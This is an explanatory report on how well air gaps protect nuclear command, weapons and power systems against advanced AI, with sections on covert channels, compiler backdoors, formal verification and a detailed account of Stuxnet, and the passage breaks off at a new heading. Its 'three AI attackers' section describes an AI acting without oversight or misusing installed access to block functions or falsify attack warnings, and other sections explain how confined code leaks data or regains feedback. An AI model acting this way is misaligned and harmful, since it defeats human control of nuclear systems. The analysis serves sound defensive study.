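# How Far Air-Gapping Protects Nuclear Systems Against Advanced AI

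## What isolation means and which nuclear systems rely on it

An air gap physically separates a computer or network from the internet and from less trusted networks, with no cable or radio link between them. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and industrial operators use air gaps to protect machines whose failure or theft would do great harm. Nuclear weapons organisations and nuclear power plants rely on them heavily, on the reasoning that a remote attacker cannot send commands to a machine that no outside network reaches. The South China Morning Post reported in 2017 that Britain's Ministry of Defence had repeatedly maintained that nobody could penetrate the operating systems of its nuclear submarines at sea, because the submarines have no internet connection there.

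Progress in AI has reopened the question of how well this separation protects nuclear systems. Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has described how AI tools already help attackers choose targets and find vulnerabilities (flaws they could use to break in). In *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems*, he also raised the prospect of AI agents that run a cyber operation from start to finish. Whether this matters to a disconnected system depends on how disconnected it really is, which differs greatly between a warhead, a submarine and a radar station.

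### What counts as an air gap

The usual technical definition of an air gap, from Shirey's (2007) *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, is an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and whose logical connection, if there is one, "is not automated". Data can still move between the systems, but only if a person moves it. Shirey's example is someone carrying a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room. The US government's glossary for national security systems uses the same wording, according to the entry *air gap (2)* in AKIT, an Estonian dictionary of information security.

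Under this definition, data can cross an air gap only when a person carries it on a disk. This stops an attacker who needs a live connection, but the disk may carry hostile code, and the person carrying it usually cannot tell.

People also use the phrase for much weaker arrangements. TechTarget, a technology publisher, includes "logical air gaps", in which encryption and access rules separate systems that sit on the same network. By Shirey's definition that is no air gap at all. Four other things often get the same name or the same trust:

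- A firewall inspects the traffic between two networks and blocks whatever its rules forbid. The networks remain joined, so a flaw in the firewall or a mistake in its rules can open a path.
- An encrypted link carries secret traffic over lines that other people share. Encryption hides the content and makes forgery hard, but the line is still there. Abaimov and Ingram (2017), in *Hacking UK Trident*, a study for the British think tank BASIC, count some networks of this kind as air-gapped, on the grounds that computers on opposite sides of the encryption cannot talk to each other. Shirey's definition excludes them, since packets cross without anyone carrying them.
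- A data diode is a hardware device that lets data pass in one direction only. A power station can use one to send reactor readings to an office network while nothing comes back. The transfer is automatic, so this is not an air gap either, though it may protect the plant well.
- A classified network can have no direct link to the internet and still be enormous. SIPRNet, the US Defense Department's network for secret material, joins computers at bases around the world, and an intruder who reaches one of them has a possible route to others.

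The term "isolated network" is useful for any network whose owner treats it as air-gapped, whether or not the separation is complete.

### How data gets across

Even a strictly air-gapped system needs some software and data from outside. Software needs updates, technicians plug in maintenance laptops, and staff carry files on removable media, such as USB drives, discs and other storage moved by hand. New equipment arrives with software already on it, which allows supply-chain compromise, meaning tampering with hardware, software or updates before they reach the user. Every isolated network also has insiders, who are people with authorised access, including contractors, whether they act knowingly or because someone has deceived them. According to Abaimov and Ingram, unsuspecting subcontractors carried Stuxnet, the malicious program that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, into the Natanz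 plant.

An article in Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine, argued that the air gap is a myth because every industrial control system has some path to the outside, such as a network connection, a serial line or a USB stick. That claim is too strong under Shirey's definition, in which people normally move data across an air gap by hand, for example on a USB stick. The practical warning still holds, because an operator who hears "air-gapped" and stops checking USB sticks has misunderstood what the gap does.

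Nuclear command, control and communications systems handle warnings of a missile attack and orders to nuclear forces. Unlike updates and files, these messages cannot wait for a courier.

### Why NC3 cannot be cut off

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack, support decisions and carry orders to nuclear forces. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, separates it from nuclear command and control proper, which is the president's exercise of authority. NC3 is the means of exercising it. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, lists five functions that the whole arrangement has to perform:

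- Force management: assigning, maintaining and supplying the weapons and the units that operate them.
- Planning: preparing and revising options for using nuclear weapons.
- Situation monitoring: collecting information on friendly forces, possible targets and world events, including signs of an attack.
- Decision-making: reviewing the situation and consulting on whether to use a weapon.
- Force direction: carrying out the decision, which may be to launch, to stop or to disable weapons.

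*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites some estimates that NC3 in the United States comprises more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Most of them also serve conventional missions. Shanahan adds that a "staggering number" of other military networks and sensors feed or could feed into NC3.

Monitoring requires data from sensors thousands of kilometres away, and force direction requires orders to reach submarines, bombers and missile crews. A long-range ballistic missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so the data and orders have to be sent automatically or nearly so. NC3 as a whole therefore cannot be air-gapped in Shirey's sense, though individual parts can be much more isolated. Designers can still keep the whole system off the internet, limit what each link carries and check that messages are genuine.

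### The systems, from most to least isolated

What follows mostly covers the United States and Britain, because other nuclear states publish far less about their systems. Their arrangements also differ. Saltini and colleagues describe China's NC3 as simpler and free of Cold War hardware, and India's and Pakistan's as more centralised, with a risk of single points of failure.

The weapon itself is probably the most isolated part. According to ExecutiveGov, officials of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that builds and maintains warheads, told government auditors that current weapons generally contain little information technology at risk because they are old. But Lin (2021) points out in *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* that electronic parts help control the precisely timed sequence of events a nuclear explosion needs, so someone could introduce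 a flaw at any stage between making a component and final assembly. New warhead designs may contain more digital equipment.

Land-based missiles and their underground launch centres also rely on isolation. Defense One's *Nuclear arsenal finds security in 8-inch floppy disks* (2014) reports that Maj. Gen. Jack Weinstein, then commander of the US intercontinental missile force, credited their security to old hardware and software and the lack of an internet connection. In the Air Force article *Missileers receive new computer capabilities*, Myers describes a trial that let crews in one launch centre go online during their shifts to study and do paperwork, using computers kept isolated from the weapon system. The isolation is therefore between machines in the same launch centre, and it depends on nobody ever connecting them.

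Submarines are the most disputed case. At sea, a British Trident submarine mainly listens to very low frequency broadcasts from shore stations. According to Abaimov and Ingram, these signals penetrate about 20 metres of water and carry roughly 300 bits per second, or about 450 words a minute. A one-megabyte file would take more than seven hours to send. Abaimov and Ingram accept that the channel is too narrow to deliver malicious software, but they think a radio signal might activate software planted earlier. A submarine near the surface can also raise an antenna to receive faster satellite data, which uses ordinary network protocols and leaves the submarine more exposed.

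When a submarine is in port for construction, refits or software updates, its systems are exposed to outside devices and networks, which is why Abaimov and Ingram call the official claim that Trident is safe from hacking "patently false". According to a reply in the UK Defence Journal, the onboard computers form a standalone system in port as well as at sea. Both can be true, because a computer may have no connection to any external network while a technician loads new software onto it. The Ministry of Defence's assurance, as reported, covers only submarines at sea.

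The claim for civil nuclear plants is similar. The energy commentator James Conca, quoted in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Industrial Information Security Policy*, ranks US plants among the best protected of all systems because their reactors' safety and control systems have no connection to business networks or the internet. This is an advocate's general statement rather than the result of a plant inspection, and it leaves out maintenance and removable media. Plants do have an advantage over NC3 because a reactor can keep running safely without orders from a distant commander.

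Warhead design and production is harder to place because it combines several kinds of network. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, distinguishes three environments in *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022): ordinary office IT, operational technology (computers that run physical equipment, such as the machines that make weapon parts), and the IT in or around the weapons themselves. Lin notes that the computers shaping high-explosive components would not connect directly to the internet, but staff must still program them and supply design data. The US has kept a moratorium on nuclear tests since the Cold War, so scientists judge the state of the stockpile largely from simulations. An intruder who secretly altered a simulation program could mislead them without access to a weapon.

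The boundaries between these networks may be less firm than described. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds, and the Department of Energy, which includes NNSA, found it on its networks. The department reported that the code had reached only business networks. Lin was generally wary of such assurances because security specialists often find that supposedly separate networks are not completely separate.

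The communications that carry nuclear orders have relied on a different kind of separation. According to Lin, many senior US officers considered the cyber threat to NC3 "fairly minimal", more because of how the system was wired than because its equipment was old. The links ran from one fixed point to another, largely cut off from the rest of the military and civilian world, and even new components used this layout. Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye* reported that the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which carries messages to US nuclear forces, used 8-inch floppy disks until June 2019, when the Air Force replaced them with solid-state storage. The Washington Times (2019) repeated what the commander of the unit responsible had told reporters: "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address". That is fair about an attacker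 on the internet, but someone could still tamper with the new storage before it is installed. The old wiring isn't permanent either. In 2014, the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that the military was moving from point-to-point lines to a network using internet protocols.

Early warning is the least isolated of these systems because its purpose is to take in outside data. Infrared satellites look for the heat of a launch, radars track objects in flight, and both send what they detect to command centres in close to real time. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes existing systems as semi-automated. The main protection against false data is comparing readings from different sensors. Saltini and colleagues explain that in the US, an alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems, such as a satellite and a radar. An intruder would have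 to falsify both consistently or reach the point where their data are combined.

### What an intruder might want

"Hacking nuclear weapons" can mean at least four things, and isolation does not protect equally against them.

An intruder who wants data, such as submarine designs or war plans, usually needs a way to get it out of the network as well as a way in. Isolation makes this difficult, though a USB stick brought in can also be used to carry data out.

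An attacker can block a function without getting any data out of the isolated system, because code that enters once can wait and then stop the system from working. Lin recounts a 2010 accident that gives some idea of the effect, in which launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for an hour because of a badly installed circuit card. Falsifying information can also work without a way out. The code might create a false warning of attack, corrupt a targeting database, or make a display show a healthy system when something is wrong. Past false alarms of Soviet attack had innocent causes, but they show what a deliberate one could look like.

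Causing a launch directly is much harder, because it means defeating people and procedures as well as computers. On a British submarine, two officers must authenticate each stage of a launch order, using codes from inside two safes. Many nuclear weapons also have a coded lock (in US usage, a permissive action link) that keeps the weapon from working until someone enters the right code. But false information could cause a launch indirectly if it convinces a leader that an attack is under way and the leader gives a genuine order. Falsification therefore seems the more worrying aim, especially in early warning systems, where isolation is weakest.

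Lin stresses that spying and sabotage use the same methods of entry, so a country that finds an intruder in its NC3 during a crisis cannot know which it is facing. It may assume sabotage even if the intruder only wanted to spy.

### Three AI attackers

An AI system could enter this picture in three quite different positions.

A state may use advanced AI as a tool. Abaimov and Ingram already considered states the most significant threat to Trident "by some margin", because they have the money, the intelligence services and the motive. AI could help a state find vulnerabilities, write exploits (working methods of using them) and sort through stolen data. The state would still supply agents, front companies and people who can walk into a building, all of which software lacks.

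An AI might instead act on its own from outside, without a government directing it. Shanahan warns that AI agents can take initiative without human intervention or even oversight, which makes their behaviour hard to predict. Such a system would have no body and no spies, so to cross a real air gap it would have to persuade, pay or deceive a person, or tamper with software or equipment on its way to the target.

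The AI may also already be inside the network because the owner installed it. Shirey defines an inside attack as one by an entity that has authorised access and uses it in ways the owner did not approve. An AI model could do this because of its own faults or because someone tampered with it before delivery. In 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, but considered its spread into neighbouring systems all but certain. A year later the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described AI as already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, with uses that include intelligence analysis and decision support. An AI installed there could block a function or falsify an assessment without any outside connection, and would need one only to send data out or receive new instructions.

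## What physical separation can guarantee in theory

Even a perfect air gap guarantees only that nobody outside can exchange data with the machine over a network. A remote attacker cannot log in or try one password after another. The gap does not stop code that was on the machine before its owner disconnected it, or code that someone carries in later.

### What an attacker loses

Remote access gives an attacker feedback as well as a way in. Intrusions usually involve a lot of trial and error, in which the intruder sends something, looks at the response and adjusts. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012), a paper on attacks against computer-controlled physical processes, puts this in one equation:

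aₖ = g(K, Iₖ)

Here aₖ is what the attacker does to the system at moment k. K is what the attacker knew about the system beforehand, Iₖ is the sensor and control data the attacker can see at that moment, and g is the rule the attacker uses to choose an action from K and Iₖ.

An attacker outside an air gap gets no information back from the target during the attack (Iₖ is empty), so they must rely entirely on what they already know (K). This has to include which equipment the target uses, which software versions it runs and how the operators respond to a fault. If the attacker is wrong about any of these, the attack may fail or the operators may notice it, and the attacker may never learn why. Well-funded attackers can reduce this uncertainty by stealing design documents or building a replica to practise on.

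Code inside an air-gapped network may be able to read the sensors directly, which weakens the protection by giving the program feedback that its programmers don't get. The program can wait for a particular reading, check whether a valve has moved and try again if it hasn't. An ordinary program can do this only in situations its programmers foresaw. A program that could work out a new approach on the spot would depend less on their foresight, which is one reason experts disagree about AI and air gaps.

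### The confinement problem

The attacker could also regain feedback if the code inside had some unintended way to send data out. Computer scientists have studied this since the early 1970s, when many customers shared one large computer. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. Engineers already knew how to stop the program from reading the customer's other files. It was much harder to make sure that the program did not pass the data to its owner, and a leak of this kind generally leaves no sign that it happened. Lampson called this the confinement problem and sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

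- Storage. The program writes the data to a file that its owner collects later. A subtler version needs no writing at all. Some systems lock a file while a program has it open, so the program can open and close a file in a pattern, and the owner can read the pattern by checking whether the file is locked.
- Legitimate outputs. The program's owner has to receive a bill, and the program can hide information in the amount. Lampson thought that a strict format for bills could cut this to a few bits or tens of bits, but that reaching zero would take much more.
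- Covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information. The program can switch between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program on the same computer can detect the machine speeding up and slowing down.

Covert channels are the hardest to deal with. The effect on the machine's speed may be tiny and hard to distinguish from noise, but as long as it isn't zero, codes from information theory can get a message through reliably, though the message takes longer when the effect is smaller.

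Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would prevent every leak. Lampson called this "total isolation" and rejected it as "quite impractical", because even reading from a disk or sharing processor time involves the supervisor, the software that manages the whole machine. He proposed instead using a supervisor that the customer trusts, listing every channel it offers and blocking each one. For covert channels, this could mean slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity until its visible behaviour matches what the customer specified. But Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

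Blocking known covert channels also reduces performance. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply to Lampson in which Steven Lipner concluded that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seemed to slow the system unreasonably. Lampson had suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate, which would reduce performance less.

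An air gap is close to total isolation, applied to a whole computer instead of one program. This is more practical than isolating a program, because the machine shares no disk, processor or supervisor with outsiders. It does share its physical surroundings with them, though. Computers give off heat, sound and radio waves, and researchers have measured such leaks in laboratories. Information also leaves legitimately on printouts and discs that staff carry out. Nobody can list every physical effect of a computer, so an air gap cannot guarantee that no covert channel exists.

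A limit on the leakage rate is more useful in practice. At one bit per second, a covert channel would leak a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four minutes, but would take about 250 years to leak a gigabyte of design data. Keeping leakage this slow protects most of the data, and the remaining risk is mainly to short secrets. A covert channel out of the machine also doesn't help an attacker get hostile code into it.

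### Why inspection is not enough

Software and files have to be brought into an air-gapped system, so its owner will want to inspect them. Cohen (1984), an early paper on computer viruses, concluded that the only provably safe policy at the time was "isolationism", which means not sharing programs or data. An air gap is less strict, because people still carry files across it.

The alternative is to detect hostile programs on arrival, but Cohen showed in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, part of the same work, that no procedure can do this perfectly. Suppose a procedure D correctly labels every program as a virus or harmless. Someone can then write a program P that runs D on its own code and infects other programs only if D labels it harmless. D's label for P is wrong either way, so D cannot exist. The proof rules out a perfect detector, but a very good one may still be possible. An owner can avoid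 much of the problem by refusing outside programs and admitting only simple data in a fixed format.

Some organisations will need outside programs anyway, and they might decide to read the source code. Programmers write source code in a form people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the binary code that the machine runs. A careful organisation could check every line of source and then compile it inside the isolated network. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a tampered compiler defeats this. Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, had given the argument as a Turing Award lecture in October 1983, according to *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). It goes as follows:

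1. A programmer can write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. The program can carry any amount of extra material and copy that as well.
2. Programmers write the C compiler in C, so they use the old compiler to translate the new one. This means that a working compiler can hold knowledge that its source no longer contains. Thompson's example was a new symbol for the vertical tab character. Someone has to tell the compiler once that the symbol stands for character number 11. After that, the source can define the symbol in terms of itself, because the working compiler already has the number.
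3. An attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it produces a version that also accepts a password the attacker knows. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon spot this.
4. The attacker therefore adds another change, which applies when the compiler compiles itself. It uses the self-copying trick to put both changes into the new compiler.
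5. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the result as the official compiler and deletes both changes from the source.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean. Yet whenever anyone recompiles the compiler, the new copy contains both changes, and every login program it produces accepts the attacker's password. Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." An attacker could use the same method in any program that handles other programs, or even in microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside a processor. Thompson thought a well-installed flaw in microcode would be almost impossible to detect.

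An air gap does not stop an attack through a compromised compiler. The compiler may have come from a reputable supplier years ago, and the flaw needs no further contact with the attacker. But the attacker has to guess correctly what the target's code will look like. Thompson's compiler looked for a particular pattern in the login program. If the target's programmers had rewritten that program in an unexpected way, the change might never have been applied, and without feedback the attacker wouldn't have known.

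*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) sets out a defence at length. The defender takes the source of the suspect compiler and compiles it with an independent one. The resulting compiler will contain different bytes from the suspect one, but it should do the same job. Using it to compile the same source should therefore give an exact copy of the suspect compiler. If it doesn't, and the build process is otherwise repeatable, the suspect compiler probably contains something that its source does not. The test misses a hidden flaw if the independent compiler has the same one, and it doesn't check the processor or reveal a flaw that is present in the source.

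### Gosler and the complexity of weapon components

James Gosler met a similar problem in the electronics of nuclear weapons. He worked for 33 years at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for most non-nuclear parts of US warheads. According to a biography from STIB (2026), a US Defense Department board, he became Sandia's first visiting scientist at the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1989, and at Sandia he developed ways of attacking cryptographic and nuclear weapon systems. The aim was to find weaknesses before an enemy did.

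In the mid-1980s, designers were replacing separate electronic controls with more complex microchips. Gosler concluded that, as a result, analysts could still find vulnerabilities in a component run by a microcontroller (a small computer on a chip) but could no longer declare that it had none.

A Sandia exercise called Chaperon, begun in 1985, supports this. One side hid flaws in software and the other searched for them. By the participants' later accounts, the searchers spent months looking and found neither of the two flaws that Gosler had planted. The more sophisticated one was in a program of fewer than 3,000 lines. NSA specialists also missed it, although Robert Morris, a senior scientist at the agency, had just told Gosler that he would have complete confidence in a program of up to 10,000 lines. In a second exercise with a different saboteur, about a hundred engineers searched and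 only Gosler found the flaw.

These are recollections of largely classified work, and outsiders can't check the details. Being unable to rule out a flaw is also not evidence that one exists. But software has grown much larger since then. Lin reports in *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* that the F-35, a fighter meant to carry both nuclear and conventional bombs, needs at least 8 million lines of code. The supply chain adds to the uncertainty. Sandia National Laboratories (2020) stated in workshop slides that developers cannot isolate themselves from the adversary or know with certainty who might interfere with a system, or where and how.

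One response is to use less software. Leveson (2019) argues in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that conservative engineering and keeping software out of critical NC3 functions helped avert nuclear catastrophe.

### What a mathematical proof adds

Where software is unavoidable, formal verification can sometimes give assurance that searching for flaws cannot. It means proving mathematically that code meets its specification, usually with a computer checking the proof. The best-known example is the seL4 microkernel, a very small operating system core that keeps programs apart and controls their access to the hardware.

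*seL4* (Heiser, 2026) reports that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and that a common rule of thumb is one to three bugs per thousand lines. The seL4 kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines. The original proof that its C code meets the specification covered 8,500 lines of code, took 11 person-years and was 200,000 lines long. The effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes roughly four times the work. This is a strong reason to verify a small kernel rather than a whole operating system.

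If its assumptions hold, the proof rules out many common attacks on the kernel, such as those that write past the end of a block of memory. Additional tools prove that the binary code has the same meaning as the C code, so users do not have to trust the compiler that produced it, which answers part of Thompson's argument. Other proofs show that the kernel can stop one program from reading or altering another's data. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the company Proofcraft has completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors.

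According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs hold only if the hardware works correctly and nobody has tampered with it. On Arm processors, the proofs also leave out about 340 lines of low-level assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The confidentiality proof covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels, so one of the leaks that Lampson described remains open. Work on proving that seL4 can block timing channels is still under way, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

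These conditions can fail in practice. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) disclosed a flaw that let a program with certain permissions crash the whole system on some 32-bit Arm processors, including in verified configurations. Every earlier version had the flaw. The proof contained no error, but it assumed that the kernel handled the processor's cache correctly, and in one case the kernel didn't. An audit for the next release found more problems in code outside the proofs, and the AI company Anthropic reported several of them.

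For an isolated nuclear system, verification could make a small, critical component, such as the software that checks incoming files, much more trustworthy. It can't show that the chip running the software is genuine, and altered chips are a real concern. It also doesn't protect against false data. A verified program that receives a fabricated radar track will process it correctly and display an attack that isn't happening.

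### Adding up small chances

None of these results gives the probability that an attack on an isolated system succeeds. An invented example can at least show how the arithmetic works. Suppose an attacker has to complete three steps:

- get hostile code onto a technician's USB stick (chance 0.1);
- have the technician plug it into the right machine (0.05, if the code is on the stick);
- have the code work there without any feedback (0.02, if it reaches the machine).

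The chance that one attempt succeeds is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. That is already alarming for a nuclear system because, as *Security at Extreme Scales* (Grosse, 2019) points out, the operators of NC3 components can't clean up and try again.

If better tools tripled the chance of success at each step, one attempt would succeed with a probability of 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.06 = 0.0027, which is 27 times as high as before. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would rise to about 93%. Whether AI would improve the odds this much is disputed.

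This argument against relying on air gaps is weaker than it looks, because it depends on 1,000 independent attempts, which an attacker on a nuclear facility is unlikely to get. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions, which are also invented.

| Assumption | Original chances | Each chance tripled |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent attempts | 9.5% | 93% |
| 10 independent attempts | 0.1% | 2.7% |
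| Up to 1,000 attempts, with a 10% risk after each failure that defenders notice and close the route | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 attempts on one machine that may not have the necessary flaw | 2% | 6% |

An attacker may get few attempts because each one needs a maintenance visit or a delivery. The risk of detection limits attempts in nearly the same way. If each failure carries a 10% risk of detection, the attacker gets about ten tries on average, even if many more were planned.

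In the last row, the same obstacle can stop every attempt. The 0.02 is now the chance that the machine has the flaw the code relies on, rather than the chance that the code works on any one try. If the flaw isn't there, every attempt fails. A single attempt still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, but repetition can't raise the total above 2%, or above 6% after the tripling.

The attacker can also benefit when attempts are not independent. If several facilities use the same component, one hidden flaw may work at all of them, and an estimate of the attacker's chance of success that treats them as separate barriers will be too low. An attacker who gets some feedback can learn from each failure, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

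## Stuxnet, the best-documented attack on an isolated nuclear facility

From about 2007 to 2010, a malicious program called Stuxnet interfered with the machinery at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, which was isolated from outside networks. Most observers believe that the United States and Israel made it.

Almost everything outsiders know about the attack comes from analysts who never had access to the plant's computers. *Stuxnet Dossier*, whose fullest version the security company Symantec published in 2011, describes the code in detail. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) matches the code against pictures of the plant from Iranian television. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) estimates the damage from reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited Natanz regularly.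 This evidence establishes the code's capabilities much better than its actual effects.

### The plant and its isolation

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and bombs need. Natanz used gas centrifuges, whose rotors spin uranium hexafluoride gas at about 63,000 revolutions a minute so that the heavier uranium collects near the wall. The IR-1 centrifuges in use at the time were arranged in groups of 164 called cascades. Each cascade had 15 stages, and gas entered at the tenth.

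The IR-1 centrifuge was an old European design that the Pakistani trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen, and according to Langner, Iran never managed to run it reliably. Up to 10% of the machines could fail in a normal year. Iran coped by building new ones faster than the old ones broke, and by adding an elaborate protection system. When a centrifuge started to vibrate, three valves cut it off so that the rest of the cascade could keep running. If cutting it off raised the gas pressure in a stage too much, an exhaust valve released the excess.

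Albright and colleagues report that the control systems at Natanz had no internet connection. Such systems use controllers, small industrial computers that engineers typically program from Windows machines connected to neither the internet nor the site's own network. The engineers write the program on one of these machines, often a laptop, and then plug the machine into the controller. The network at Natanz was therefore isolated, but people regularly carried programs into it by hand. It is unclear how complete the isolation was, because Iran never let inspectors look closely at the control equipment.

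### The valve attack

The oldest known version of Stuxnet acted on the valves of the protection system. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, traces it to November 2005, when someone registered the internet servers it would contact. In November 2007, someone submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service.

This version spread only inside project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers, so it moved when people carried these files on a USB stick or emailed them. It exploited a weakness in Step 7 that Siemens patched in 2012, but no flaw in Windows.

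Once the code reached a computer with Step 7, it checked whether it was in the right plant by comparing the labels engineers had given each valve and sensor with an expected layout of modules, cascades and stages. That layout matched what was publicly known about Natanz, including the 15 stages and 164 centrifuges in each cascade. If the labels fitted, the code selected six of a module's 18 cascades and waited, possibly for a month or more, until the plant was running steadily.

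The code then recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop. The recording went to both the operators' screens and the plant's own control program, so automatic alarms had nothing to react to. Meanwhile, the code closed the valves on most of the centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) puts the number at 110 of the 164 in each cascade. Gas kept flowing into the other 54, and the pressure rose.

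One condition that ended the attack was a pressure near the feed stage of five times normal. The institute's analysts estimated the normal pressure at the rotor wall at 20 to 30 torr, and the gas turns solid at about 130 torr. Five times normal is therefore 100 to 150 torr, enough to leave solid material on the rotor and unbalance it. If the 24 centrifuges in the feed stage survived, the attack could destroy up to 30 centrifuges in each cascade, or about 18% of them.

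Langner thinks the attackers mainly wanted to wear the rotors out early, because destroying hundreds at once would have led Iranian engineers to the cause. It is uncertain whether the valve attack achieved even this. The institute found that up to 20% of centrifuges crashed in the plant's first phase, and that average output per machine fell sharply in late 2008 and early 2009. Sabotage could explain both, but so could inexperienced operators running a bad design.

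### The rotor-speed attack

The valve version was programmed to stop spreading after 4 July 2009. The attackers had already compiled the first known copy of its successor on 22 June. The new version targeted the frequency converters, the power supplies that set the speed of the centrifuge motors, instead of the valves.

According to Symantec, Stuxnet looked for a particular Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters from either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. The motors driven by the converters also had to be running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. After about 13 days of suitable readings, the code set the converters to 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes and then let the plant return to normal. About 27 days later, it set them to 2 Hz and then to 1,064 Hz, which took 50 minutes in all. The two attacks then alternated, with a similar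 wait before each one.

These numbers are the best evidence that Natanz was the target. Officials who followed Iran's programme told Albright and colleagues that the IR-1's design frequency was 1,064 or 1,065 Hz. Its aluminium rotor breaks at between 1,400 and 1,432 Hz, so 1,410 Hz would probably tear it apart.

But the motors may never have reached the target speed. The code set the Finnish converters to speed up by 0.3525 Hz per second, which adds about 317 Hz over 15 minutes. A centrifuge that started at 1,007 Hz, Iran's usual setting, would reach about 1,324 Hz before the attack ended, and one that started at 1,064 Hz would reach about 1,381 Hz. A rotor might still break at these speeds, because it vibrates violently at certain frequencies. The extent of the slowdown is also uncertain. Langner describes the centrifuges coming almost to a stop, while Albright and colleagues thought they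 might lose less than 200 Hz in the time available.

Langner points out that only the valve version used the 21-second recording, though many accounts attribute it to the rotor version. The rotor version suspended the controller's normal program, which left the last speed readings in the controller's memory. Any screen that took its data from there would have shown a constant speed, which is normal for centrifuges. This disguise was much cruder than the recording, and Langner thinks that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the speed change if they had taken off their ear protection.

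The rotor version also spread far more aggressively, through local networks and on USB sticks, including to computers without any Siemens software. To do this, it exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched. Most accounts call them zero-days, meaning vulnerabilities unknown to those who could fix them, but a security magazine had published details of one, in the printing system, in April 2009, 17 months before Microsoft fixed it. From 2010 the program also carried digital certificates stolen from two hardware companies, which made parts of it look like legitimate drivers.

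By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, around 60% of them in Iran. The count includes only machines that could reach the attackers' servers over the internet, so it leaves out the isolated ones the attackers cared about most.

VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010, about a year after the first known copy of the rotor version. Somebody submitted the valve version to the scanning service more than five years before Symantec announced what it was. Symantec recognised it only because its analysts had learned what to look for from the later versions.

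### How many centrifuges Iran lost

The usual figure of 1,000 centrifuges comes from Albright and colleagues, who concluded that Iran had replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010. That was more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed by November 2009. The clearest sign was in module A26, whose 18 cascades the IAEA reported on every few months.

| Date | Cascades enriching uranium | Under vacuum but not enriching | With centrifuges disconnected |
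|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Something went badly wrong in A26 between November and January, a few months after the rotor version appeared. Ordinary breakage is unlikely to explain this, because at 10% a year even a plant running all 8,692 machines would lose only about 870 in twelve months.

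The link to Stuxnet is still circumstantial. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used either of the two makes of converter, and the IAEA didn't know which ones were there. They considered whether a batch of badly made centrifuges was to blame instead, but this wouldn't explain why the machines had worked for so long before failing. Iranian officials gave conflicting accounts. President Ahmadinejad admitted that foreign software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", while the head of the atomic energy organisation said that staff had caught it before it did any harm.

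The damage did not stop enrichment, and Iran's monthly output of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010. A draft report by the same institute, quoted in 2011 by the news digest Daily Alert, concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. Langner estimated that the attack set the Iranian programme back by two years. His estimate is hard to test because it depends on how well the plant would have run without sabotage. He also accepted that Stuxnet had not cut production significantly.

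### The dispute over how the code got in

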